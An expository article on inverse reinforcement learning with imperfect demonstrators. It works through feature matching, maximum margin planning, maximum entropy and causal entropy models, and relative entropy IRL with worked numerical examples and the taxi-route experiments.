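# Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning and imperfect demonstrations

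## Why a demonstrator's behaviour does not settle its reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which scores what an agent does, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour, such as recorded drives or the movements of a robot arm under human control, and looks for a reward function that explains it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivated the approach with highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane, among other things, and even people who drive well cannot say how much weight they give each one. A reward also transfers better than copied behaviour because, as Arora and Doshi (2018) note in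 *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a slight change in the environment can make a learned course of action useless while the reward behind it still applies.

Most papers call the person or system that supplies the behaviour an expert, but "demonstrator" is the safer word because demonstrators make mistakes. These mistakes make the reward hard to infer from the behaviour, as does the fact that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) and the relative entropy method that Boularias, Kober and Peters published in 2011 dealt with both problems by assigning a probability to every course of action open to the demonstrator. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described a descendant of the 2008 method as the most popular formulation in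 the field.

### States, policies and feature counts

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of sequential decision-making. It has a set of states (for a driver, where the car is), a set of actions (turn left, go straight on), a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action together, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its discounted rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

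Much of the literature assumes a linear reward. The designer picks some measurable features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Adding up each feature along a trajectory gives the feature counts f(τ), and the return is θ·f(τ), where θ is the list of unknown weights. In their study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 such counts, which were the miles driven on each category of road and the number of each kind of turn. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected return equals θ multiplied by its average feature counts, so two policies with the same averages have the same expected return.

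In the example used throughout, a demonstrator travels between two towns by one of three routes, A, B or C. The only feature, perhaps the number of fast stretches of road, has a count of 2 on route A, 1 on B and 0 on C. The demonstrator takes A on 60 percent of trips, B on 30 percent and C on 10 percent, so the average feature count is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.5. The learner is given the trips and the feature but not its weight θ.

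### Many rewards, one behaviour

Suppose first that the demonstrator is flawless and always takes route A. Any positive θ makes A the best route, so 0.01 and 100 explain the trips equally well. So does θ = 0, because every route then earns nothing and all behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy. It was a key issue even when their learner knew the demonstrator's entire policy rather than just a sample of trajectories, so more data of the same kind would not solve it.

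A designer can rule out the all-zero reward by hand, but other ambiguities are harder to spot. The best policy stays the same if the reward is multiplied by a positive number. It also stays the same under potential shaping, which adds a function of the current state and subtracts its discounted expected value at the next state. For this reason, Arora and Doshi advise against judging an inferred reward by its numerical distance from the true one. Counting the states in which two policies differ is also a poor test, since one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. They prefer to compare the returns that the inferred reward's policy and the demonstrator's policy earn under the true reward. This test works only in experiments where the researcher has specified the true reward.

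### The ways a demonstrator falls short

When the demonstrator mixes the three routes, the trips by B and C are errors if θ is positive, and the trips by A and B are errors if θ is negative. All three routes are optimal only if θ is zero, so a learner that treats every trip as optimal infers a reward that carries no information. Imperfect data therefore makes the ambiguity worse unless the learner models how mistakes occur.

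Some mistakes are random slips with no consistent direction. For example, a driver might miss a turning one day and take it the next. The common model of these slips has one parameter, the inverse temperature β, which sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better options. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and at very large β it almost always chooses the best option.

A systematic mistake affects behaviour in the same way every time. A driver who wrongly believes that the fast road is always jammed will avoid it on every trip, and the record will look just like that of a driver who dislikes fast roads. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) models slips and systematic mistakes separately. Each demonstrator has a deviation ε, which shifts the reward as that demonstrator perceives it, and another parameter that adds variance to the choice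 of actions. The distinction affects how much extra data can help. According to an analysis in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the demonstrator's behaviour fits a reward somewhat different from the true one, the learner converges on that different reward, and no number of demonstrations removes the bias.

A demonstrator may leave out a good trajectory because it lacks the ability or resources to carry it out, and the trajectory's absence from the data is then no evidence about its reward. A demonstrator can also be skilled at some tasks and not others. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) gives the example of one demonstrator who is adept at washing dishes and another who is adept at vacuuming. Its model lets expertise vary from state to state, from 1 (the optimal policy) down towards 0 (nearly uniform random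 action).

That example already involves more than one demonstrator, and groups bring a problem of their own. Many imitation methods implicitly assume a single source of demonstrations, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) observe in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, and with several sources someone has to decide whom to imitate or how to combine them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes up the case in which every member of the group is imperfect, each to a different degree. Estimating who is good seems to be easy when skill varies a lot and hard when it does not. In the experiments of *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a scoring model estimated expertise levels spread between 0.1 and 0.9 with errors below 0.004. When all the levels lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the error rose to around 0.1 on most tasks, which is as large as the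 quantities being estimated. (A second stage of training corrected many of the resulting wrong labels.)

Real people mix these kinds of imperfection, and not all of what looks like noise is error. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) collected one demonstration from each of 40 non-experts, who operated a robot to put toppings on ice cream. Thirty-four succeeded, using a variety of policies. Fourteen participants shook the jar slightly to check the robot's grip, and 17 poured out a little first to see whether the jar was in the right place. The researchers concluded that adding noise to perfect demonstrations imitates human noise poorly. *AWLS* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, used added noise but acknowledges in its appendix that random disturbances around a good action capture shaky execution, not hesitation, repeated grasps or indirect paths. Experiments with artificial noise are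 therefore good evidence about slips but weak evidence about other kinds of imperfection.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to sidestep the ambiguity of the reward. Since the expected return is θ multiplied by the average feature counts, a learner whose averages equal the demonstrator's earns the demonstrator's return, whatever θ is. The learner never has to find out θ. Approximate matching is enough for approximate equality. Write f_L and f_D for the average feature counts of the learner and the demonstrator, and suppose that the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Then

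|θ·f_L − θ·f_D| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖f_L − f_D‖ ≤ ‖f_L − f_D‖,

so if the two lists of averages lie within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε. Matching is also necessary if the guarantee is to cover every linear reward, because any difference between the averages is a difference in return under some choice of weights.

Their algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round, it finds weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to ε or less. At that point, a suitable mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the demonstrator's averages. The mixture picks one policy at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout.

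Those averages are estimated from a finite sample. With k features, each between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng proved that (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ) trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. For ten features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.5 (5 percent of the largest possible return) and 95 percent confidence, this is about 48,000. That is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice. If the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation.

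However, the guarantee does not ensure that the learner does as well as possible. A learner that matches an average count of 1.5 earns 1.5θ. If θ is positive, always taking route A would earn 2θ. The difference of 0.5θ is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap, which is the best achievable return minus the demonstrator's return. A learner that matches the demonstrator's features also has this gap.

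Matching replaces the ambiguity about rewards with an ambiguity about what the learner should do. Ziebart and colleagues objected that many policies, and many mixtures of policies, produce the same counts. In the three-route example, the demonstrator's own proportions give 1.5, but so do half A and half B, or three-quarters A and one-quarter C. In general, the learner matches the demonstrator if it takes C with probability c, A with probability 0.5 + c and B with probability 0.5 − 2c, for any c from 0 to 0.25.

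### Where maximum margin planning breaks

Another response is to add a requirement that selects one reward from the many. Ng and Russell had suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed policy from other policies, and Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, turned a similar requirement into an efficient method for planning the routes of outdoor robots. They look for the smallest weights under which each demonstrated trajectory scores better than every alternative by a margin that grows with how different the alternative is. This excludes the all-zero reward whenever the data allow it. The method can also work with very little data. In one test, training on a single example path on a satellite image produced a planner that kept to the road, while training on a different path produced one that chose routes hidden among the trees.

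Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that a problem arises when no reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They expected this to happen often, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's model leaves out something the demonstrator could see.

The three routes are such a case. Take ten trips, six by A, three by B and one by C, and require the chosen route to beat each of the others by a margin of 1. A trip by A requires 2θ ≥ θ + 1, so θ must be at least 1. A trip by C requires 0 ≥ θ + 1, so θ must be at most −1. A trip by B requires both at once. Ratliff and colleagues anticipated such conflicts and included slack variables, which permit violations but penalise them. With slack, the method returns an answer. If the penalty is proportional to the violation, the total slack is 10 at θ = 0, falls only to 9 at θ = 1,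 and rises again beyond that. At θ = 1 the best route is A, so a planner takes A on every trip, with a feature count of 2 instead of 1.5. If the true weight is positive, this improves on the demonstrator, but it does not describe the demonstrator, who took other routes on four trips in ten.

The weight is also a poor measure of preference. A demonstrator who took A on 90 percent of trips and split the rest evenly between B and C would lead to the same least-slack weight of 1. If one of the ten trips moves from A to B, making the counts five, four and one, the total slack is lowest at θ = 0, so the reward is degenerate again even though this demonstrator takes A five times as often as C.

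### Entropy and relative entropy

A model that assigns probabilities to trajectories can fit all ten trips, but many distributions match the feature counts. The entropy methods choose among them using two quantities from information theory.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution P, it is H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x), summed over all outcomes x. A choice between two roads with probabilities of 50 percent each has entropy ln 2, or about 0.693, which is the maximum for two outcomes. With probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325. With 100 and 0 percent, it is zero because the choice is certain.

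Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. For P relative to Q it is Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). If P is the 90–10 split and Q the even one, this is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.368. If Q is instead an 80–20 split, which is closer to P, it drops to about 0.037. Relative entropy is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric, since swapping P and Q in the first example gives 0.511, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that P allows.

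When Q is uniform, the relative entropy is the maximum entropy minus the entropy of P, which here is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Making a distribution as spread out as possible is therefore the same as keeping it as close as possible to a uniform one.

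## Maximum entropy: a probability for every trajectory

Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that a learner has to choose among mixtures only because the demonstrator is imperfect. If the demonstrator took route A every time, its average feature count would be 2, and only one distribution over the three routes has that average. An average of 1.5 matches no single route, so the learner has to mix routes and needs a rule for choosing the mixture.

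Some of the matching mixtures describe the demonstrator badly. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm combines policies that are each optimal under some weight. Route A is best when θ is positive, C is best when it is negative, and B can only tie for best, so the algorithm will normally return three-quarters A and one-quarter C. This mixture has the right average but gives B a probability of zero, even though the demonstrator took B on three trips in ten. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues contrasted such mixtures with their own model, which gives every demonstrated trajectory a probability above zero.

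They choose the matching distribution with the highest entropy. The principle comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued that any other matching distribution would favour some trajectories for reasons not found in the feature counts. Gleave and Toyer mention another justification, based on a game. A forecaster announces a distribution, and an adversary picks the true one from all those that fit the data. The forecaster's loss is −ln P for the outcome that occurs, so it is larger for outcomes the forecaster thought less likely. The maximum entropy distribution minimises the worst-case expected loss. In the three-route example, half A and half B has an entropy of 0.693, and three-quarters A and one-quarter C has 0.562. A distribution between these two has the highest entropy, 0.901, slightly above the 0.898 of the demonstrator's own proportions.

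### From the principle to a formula

The problem is to maximise H(P) subject to two constraints: the average feature counts under P must equal the demonstrator's average f_D, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here θ and λ, and looks for the peak of

−Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f_D) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1).

At the peak, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero, which means that −ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0. Solving for P(τ) gives

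P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)), summed over all trajectories.

The set-up did not include a reward, but the multiplier θ, introduced to enforce the match with the demonstrator's feature counts, takes the place of the weights in a linear reward. Two trajectories with the same return have the same probability, and each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.72. This amounts to assuming that mistakes become exponentially rarer as the return they lose increases. The inverse temperature β does not appear separately because only the product of β and the reward weights affects behaviour, and θ stands for that product.

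The same weights come out of a more familiar statistical procedure, maximum likelihood, which looks for the θ that makes the observed trajectories most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·f_D − ln Z(θ),

and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f_D − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

the observed feature counts minus those the model expects. When the model visits fast roads less often than the demonstrator did, the weight on fast roads goes up. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the counts match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal return applies. With a single feature, the second derivative of L is minus the variance of the feature count, which is never positive. L therefore has no false peaks where an algorithm could get stuck.

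For the three routes, starting at θ = 0 gives each route a probability of one-third, so the expected count is 1 and the gradient is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Moving θ to 0.5 raises the expected count to 1.32, and a further step of 0.18 raises it to 1.42. To solve for θ exactly, we can write x for exp(θ). The matching condition is then (2x² + x)/(x² + x + 1) = 1.5, which simplifies to x² − x − 3 = 0, so x is about 2.30 and θ about 0.83. The fitted probabilities are about 62, 27 and 12 percent. They differ a little from the demonstrator's 60, 30 and 10 because the model only has to match the average count.

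Unlike the least-slack solution of maximum margin planning, this weight depends on how consistent the demonstrator is. It rises to 1.99 for the demonstrator who takes A on 90 percent of trips, where the margin method gave 1, and falls to 0.64 for the one who takes A five times, B four times and C once, where the margin method gave 0.

If the demonstrator's record is flawless, with every trip by A, the observed count is 2, and the model reaches that count only as θ goes to infinity. Feature averages from a finite sample are uncertain, so the fix is to allow a margin of error on each one. Ziebart and colleagues noted that this is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of each feature's weight. With a tolerance of 0.1 on the count, the weight for this demonstrator is 2.38 instead of infinite. Ziebart and colleagues also noted that the error bounds for the averages grow only with the logarithm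 of the number of features, so adding features requires relatively little extra data.

### Adding up routes without listing them

The gradient needs an average over all trajectories, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the listing with two passes through the environment. The backward pass begins at the destination, which gets the value 1, and works towards the start. At each state s it computes

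Z(s) = Σ exp(reward of action a in s) × Z(next state), summed over the actions a,

so that Z(s) equals the sum of exp(return) over every way of finishing the trip from s. The probability of an action is its share of that sum. The forward pass begins with a probability of 1 at the start, spreads it through the network according to these action probabilities, and adds up how often each state receives a visit. Multiplying the visits by the features gives the expected counts.

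In an example from the 2008 paper, three paths of equal reward connect two places. One road leads from the start directly to the destination (path 3), and another leads to a fork where it divides into paths 1 and 2. If each path has a reward of zero, the backward pass gives the fork a value of 2, because there are two ways to finish from there, and the start a value of 3. The road to the fork therefore gets two-thirds of the probability and path 3 gets one-third. Paths 1 and 2 split the fork's share evenly, so all three paths have a probability of one-third.

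Other researchers had modelled noisy demonstrators one decision at a time, making the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of the best return available after it. At the start, both roads lead to equally good trips, so each gets 50 percent. The fork then splits one road's share in half, so the three paths get 25, 25 and 50 percent. Because probability is divided separately at each junction, a path through many junctions loses some at every one. This effect is called label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as text. It can even make the best path less likely than a worse one. If path 1 has a return of 0.3 and the others 0, the decision-by-decision model gives path 1 about 33 percent and path 3 about 43 percent, while the maximum entropy model gives them about 40 and 30. Label bias also distorts the inferred reward, since the learning algorithm can account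 for the shortage of trips through busy junctions only by adjusting the reward.

People may not treat every path as a separate option. In the maximum entropy model, splitting one of two equally good roads into two nearly identical lanes raises the probability of taking that road from one-half to two-thirds. A driver who thinks of the two lanes as one road would still take it half the time, so the model with the 50–50 first choice describes that driver better.

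### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and Porto

The original test used 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. Ziebart and colleagues represented Pittsburgh as a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They discarded roughly 30 percent of about 13,000 trips as too short, too roundabout or too noisy. They then trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its origin and destination.

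| Model | Route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Decision-by-decision model, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Decision-by-decision model, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvements were statistically significant at the 1 percent level, but the gain over the decision-by-decision model was only about one percentage point of distance. Removing label bias had a larger effect on the probabilities. It raised the average log-probability of a trip from −7.91 to −6.85, which makes a typical trip almost three times as probable if the logarithms are natural. To save computing time, the researchers compared each demonstrated path with only a limited class of reasonably good paths, so the experiment did not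 quite test the full model. In work that Ziebart and colleagues later reviewed, adding time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion improved the predictions further, to 82.6 percent of distance.

However, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the algorithm published in 2008 computes the expected feature counts only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. They wrote an exact version, which also handles trajectories of different lengths, and compared the two on a small grid world where the agent slips on ice. The value a planner loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one was 55 with the exact version and 634 with the 2008 algorithm. On 5,808 held-out taxi trips from Porto, the exact version again did best, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than predicting the shortest route and about as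 badly as random weights. Both algorithms are meant to fit the same model, so the Porto result counts against the old procedure for fitting the weights and in favour of the model.

### Luck that looks like choice

On a road network, turning left always leads to the same street. In many other settings, the same action can have different outcomes. To handle these, the 2008 paper imagined settling every chance event in advance. Once the outcomes are fixed, the environment has no randomness left and the exponential formula applies, so the learner can average the formula over all possible sets of outcomes. This is usually too much to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that chance has a limited effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set of outcomes, which gives

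P(τ) ≈ exp(θ·f(τ)) × (the probability of the chance outcomes along τ) / Z(θ).

Snoswell and colleagues later derived the same formula without the approximation. Among the distributions that match the feature counts, the formula gives the one closest in relative entropy to the distribution produced by the environment's transition probabilities alone. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning adds a baseline policy to that reference distribution. The formula therefore solves a well-posed problem exactly, but that problem poorly describes someone facing real uncertainty.

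An agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble worth 3 or −3 at even odds, so the gamble's expected payoff is 0. With θ = 1 on the payoff, the trajectory formula gives the safe option a weight of exp(1) = 2.72, winning the gamble ½ exp(3) = 10.04, and losing it ½ exp(−3) = 0.02. The gamble therefore gets about 79 percent of the probability, almost all of it for winning. No policy could produce this distribution, because an agent that always gambled would still win only half the time.

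The approximation causes only part of the error. Averaging correctly over the outcomes still gives the gamble a probability of 45 percent, because each term in the average describes a person who knows how the coin will land before choosing. More generally, Gleave and Toyer note that if an action leads to some outcome with probability ε, no policy can make a trajectory containing that outcome more probable than ε, yet the formula can give it an arbitrarily high probability if the return is high enough. In an example they simplify from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can take a long, safe path to a reward of 1 or a shortcut with an even chance of losing 100. If later rewards are discounted enough, the formula predicts the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

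### Maximum causal entropy

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixed the problem by changing which entropy the learner maximises. The entropy of a whole trajectory combines the randomness of the demonstrator's actions with the randomness of the environment's responses. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. For example, an action that leads to a fair coin toss gains ln 2, or about 0.69, in entropy whether or not the demonstrator cares about the outcome. Osa and colleagues call this "bonus entropy" and note that it can produce policies that simply head for the most random parts of the environment.

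Causal entropy excludes the environment's contribution. It is the expected sum of −ln π(a|s) over the decisions in a trajectory, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which applies the idea to very large populations, explains that "causal" means each action may depend on past states but not on future ones. For example, the demonstrator cannot use the result of a coin toss to decide whether to bet on it.

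As before, attach a multiplier θ to the feature-matching constraint. For a fixed θ, the learner then needs the policy that maximises the expected sum of θ·f(s,a) − ln π(a|s), where f(s,a) is the list of features for a single step. This is the soft-optimal policy: it earns reward and gets a bonus for randomness in its own choices. The solution works backwards from the last decision. Suppose the actions there are worth Q(a). The task is to choose probabilities that maximise

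Σ π(a) (Q(a) − ln π(a)).

Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, makes π(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)). Substituting this back gives a maximum value of ln Σ exp(Q(a)), which becomes the value V of being in that state. At the decision before, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state, and the same calculation repeats. With γ discounting both later rewards and later entropy, the result is the soft Bellman equations:

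Q(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summed over the next states s′

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)), summed over the actions a

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials in the second line acts as a softened maximum over actions, since the largest term dominates but the others still contribute. Replacing it with a plain maximum gives the ordinary Bellman equations for an optimal policy. The softened maximum applies only to actions because the demonstrator chooses them. The first line averages over outcomes, since the demonstrator does not control those.

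The trajectory formula softens both. It replaces the average in the first line with ln Σ P(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)), which gives the gamble a value of 2.31. Ziebart and colleagues described this as an agent that can ignore the true odds and pick the next state, at a penalty of −ln P. In the gamble, the penalty for picking the win is ln 2, so the win is worth 3 − 0.69 = 2.31 and beats the safe option. The causal model gives the gamble its true average value of 0, and therefore a probability of exp(0)/(exp(0) + exp(1)), or about 27 percent.

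When each action has only one possible outcome and the starting state is fixed, the two models give every trajectory the same probability, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also points out. Without discounting, the log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of Q − V over its decisions. Each Q contains the V of the next state, with no averaging over possible next states, so all the V terms cancel except the first. This leaves θ·f(τ) − V(start), which is the 2008 formula with ln Z equal to V(start). The choice between the models therefore made no difference for the taxi study's road network.

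Fitting θ also works as before. The backward pass solves the soft Bellman equations, the forward pass computes the expected feature counts, and the gradient is again the observed counts minus the expected counts. With a small sample, however, the observed counts may be impossible to match. Suppose the demonstrator gambles on three occasions out of ten and wins all three. The average observed payoff is then 1.6, but no policy can average more than 1. The choices themselves are still ordinary, and a weight of 0.85 makes three gambles in ten most likely. Gleave and Toyer show that matching the features and maximising the likelihood of the actions agree when the outcomes in the data follow the true odds, which is a reasonable approximation only for large samples.

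The 2010 experiments were simulations with deliberately imperfect demonstrators. The most direct comparison of the two formulas used three agents that chased or avoided each other on a four-by-four grid where moves sometimes failed. In each of six settings, the researchers trained both models on five trajectories of 40 steps and tested them on a sixth. The causal model consistently predicted the agents' actions better. It did so even though its assumption about mistakes was not exactly right, since the demonstrators' randomness came from varying how far ahead they planned. In another test, maximum margin planning failed on noisy demonstrations of a hovering helicopter because no optimal behaviour had the demonstrated features. The controller that was optimal under the causal model's learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

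### What a cautious demonstrator appears to want

The two models also give different estimates of the demonstrator's reward. Suppose the demonstrator's true weight on the payoff is 1 and they gamble on 27 percent of occasions. With plenty of data, the causal model recovers the weight of 1. The trajectory formula has to match the average payoff of 0.73, which it does with a weight of only 0.05, because a larger weight would imply frequent wins that the demonstrations don't contain. The estimate therefore implies that the demonstrator hardly cares about the payoff, and it leads the learner to predict gambling on 49 percent of occasions.

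Even for a demonstrator who never gambles, the fitted weight is 0.12 and the formula predicts a 49 percent share of gambles, the lowest it can predict at any payoff weight. The causal weight for this demonstrator grows without limit as data accumulate. This is also a problem, because a demonstrator who avoids the gamble because they dislike risk looks the same as one who makes very few mistakes.

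The error is easier to see if the learner has a separate weight for each outcome. The demonstrator who gambles 27 percent of the time wins on about 13 percent of occasions, loses on 13 percent and plays safe on 73 percent. The trajectory formula fits these figures exactly when winning and losing are each worth 1 less than the safe option. If the safe option is worth 1, the formula therefore assigns both outcomes a value of 0, although their true values are 3 and −3. A planner with this reward would turn down a guaranteed win in a new environment and take the safe option. The causal model cannot determine the two values from these data either, because the data constrain only their average. But the true values are among those that fit the causal model, while the trajectory formula rules them out.

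Snoswell and colleagues may have seen the same effect on the ice. Even an optimal policy reaches the goal in only about 82 percent of attempts, because the agent sometimes slips. When the demonstrations included the failed attempts, the error in the learned reward levelled off above zero no matter how many demonstrations the learner saw. When the researchers removed the failures, the error fell to zero. If a model treats outcomes as choices, the learned reward has to account for the failures even though they were bad luck.

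## Relative entropy: comparing demonstrations with a baseline policy

Under the maximum entropy model, a demonstrator with no preferences would take all three routes equally often, and the reward accounts for any departure from that. Real drivers rarely start from equal use. If most drivers in the area take route C out of habit, a demonstrator who takes it on only one trip in ten is avoiding it more strongly than a comparison with equal use would suggest. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) compares the demonstrations with an explicit baseline policy, and the reward describes how the demonstrator differs from it.

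### Deriving the distribution

Let Q(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when the baseline policy acts in the environment. It is the product of the environment's transition probabilities along τ and the baseline's probabilities for the actions. The method looks for the distribution P with the smallest relative entropy to Q. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the average count of each feature i under P must lie within a slack ε_i of the demonstrator's average:

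|Σ P(τ) f_i(τ) − f_D,i| ≤ ε_i.

The mathematics comes from a general paper on estimating distributions, *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization* (Dudík and Schapire, 2006). *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization and an Application to Species Distribution Modeling* (Dudík, Phillips and Schapire, 2007) gives a longer treatment. In the species application, the outcomes are the cells of a map, the features are properties such as temperature and elevation, and the data are recorded sightings of a bird. Q corresponds to a default estimate, the distribution a researcher would choose with no data.

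The slack is the margin of error on feature averages that the maximum entropy method also allows. Dudík and colleagues point out that without it, even the true distribution would almost always violate the constraints, and with enough features the model could have to assign zero probability to every value missing from the sample.

To solve the problem with a single feature, split the absolute value into two constraints, one for falling short of the demonstrator's average and one for exceeding it. Give them the multipliers μ₊ and μ₋, neither of which can be negative, and let λ be the multiplier for the total probability. With θ = μ₊ − μ₋, the expression to minimise over P is

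Σ P(τ) ln(P(τ)/Q(τ)) − θ(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f_D) − ε(μ₊ + μ₋) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1).

The model cannot miss by ε in both directions at once, so at least one of the two multipliers is zero and their sum is |θ|. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives ln(P(τ)/Q(τ)) + 1 − θ f(τ) + λ = 0. With several features, the solution is

P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ Q(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)).

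This is the maximum entropy formula with each trajectory weighted by its baseline probability. Substituting it back leaves a function of θ alone, called the dual, which the learner has to maximise:

g(θ) = θ·f_D − ln Z(θ) − Σ ε_i|θ_i|.

The first two terms are the maximum entropy log-likelihood, with Q now inside Z, and the third is the penalty that comes with the slack. At the maximum, the model's average for a feature is exactly ε_i below the demonstrator's if the feature's weight is positive, and exactly ε_i above it if the weight is negative. If the weight is zero, the model's average is within ε_i of the demonstrator's. With only one feature, θ is therefore zero unless the demonstrator's average differs from the baseline's by more than ε. The slope of g contains an average over all trajectories, which Boularias and colleagues estimate from sampled trajectories when they have no model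 of the environment.

Because the formula multiplies by Q, no reward can make a trajectory possible if the baseline rules it out. Suppose the baseline takes A on 70 percent of trips, B on 30 percent and C never. The model can match the average count of 1.5 by splitting its trips evenly between A and B, but it gives zero probability to C, which the demonstrator took on one trip in ten. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for soft-optimal policies, whose trajectory distributions rule out exactly what the reference measure rules out. A baseline therefore needs to give some probability to everything a demonstrator might do, including mistakes.

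### Setting the slack

Boularias and colleagues set ε_i with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. For n independent values that lie in a range of width R, the chance that the average exceeds its true value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²/R²). The paper's formula is

ε_i = R_i √(−ln(1 − δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of demonstrations and R_i is the range of feature i at a single step multiplied by the sum of the discount factors.

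The paper calls δ a "confidence probability" and also an upper bound on the probability of a large error. Only the first description fits the formula. Putting ε_i into Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(ln(1 − δ)) = 1 − δ, so δ = 0.95 allows at most a 5 percent chance of a large error. The formula also widens the slack as δ approaches 1, as it should if δ measures confidence.

The two readings of δ give very different slacks. For ten trips between the towns, with counts ranging from 0 to 2, δ = 0.95 gives a slack of 0.77. Reading δ as the chance of failure and entering 0.05 gives a slack of 0.10, and Hoeffding's inequality then allows a failure rate of up to 95 percent.

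Even with the right reading, the formula covers an error in only one direction and for only one feature. Dudík and Schapire allow for both directions and for all the features together. In the notation used here, if there are k features and the overall chance of failure is to be at most p, their argument gives

ε_i = R_i √(ln(2k/p) / (2n)).

For the ten trips, this raises the slack from 0.77 to 0.86. The number of features matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. With 290 features, as in one of the 2011 experiments, the slack on each feature would be about 1.8 times what the original formula gives.

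The number of demonstrations matters more, because the slack shrinks as demonstrations are added. With a uniform baseline and no slack, the three-route example gives θ = 0.83, as before. With a slack of 0.2, the model's average only has to reach 1.3, and θ falls to 0.47. With a slack of 0.5 or more, θ is zero, because the uniform baseline's average of 1 is already close enough to the demonstrator's 1.5. At 95 percent confidence, ten trips leave a slack above 0.5, so the learned reward is zero. If the demonstrator's average stayed at 1.5, it would take 24 trips for θ to rise above zero and about 150 to reduce the slack to 0.2.

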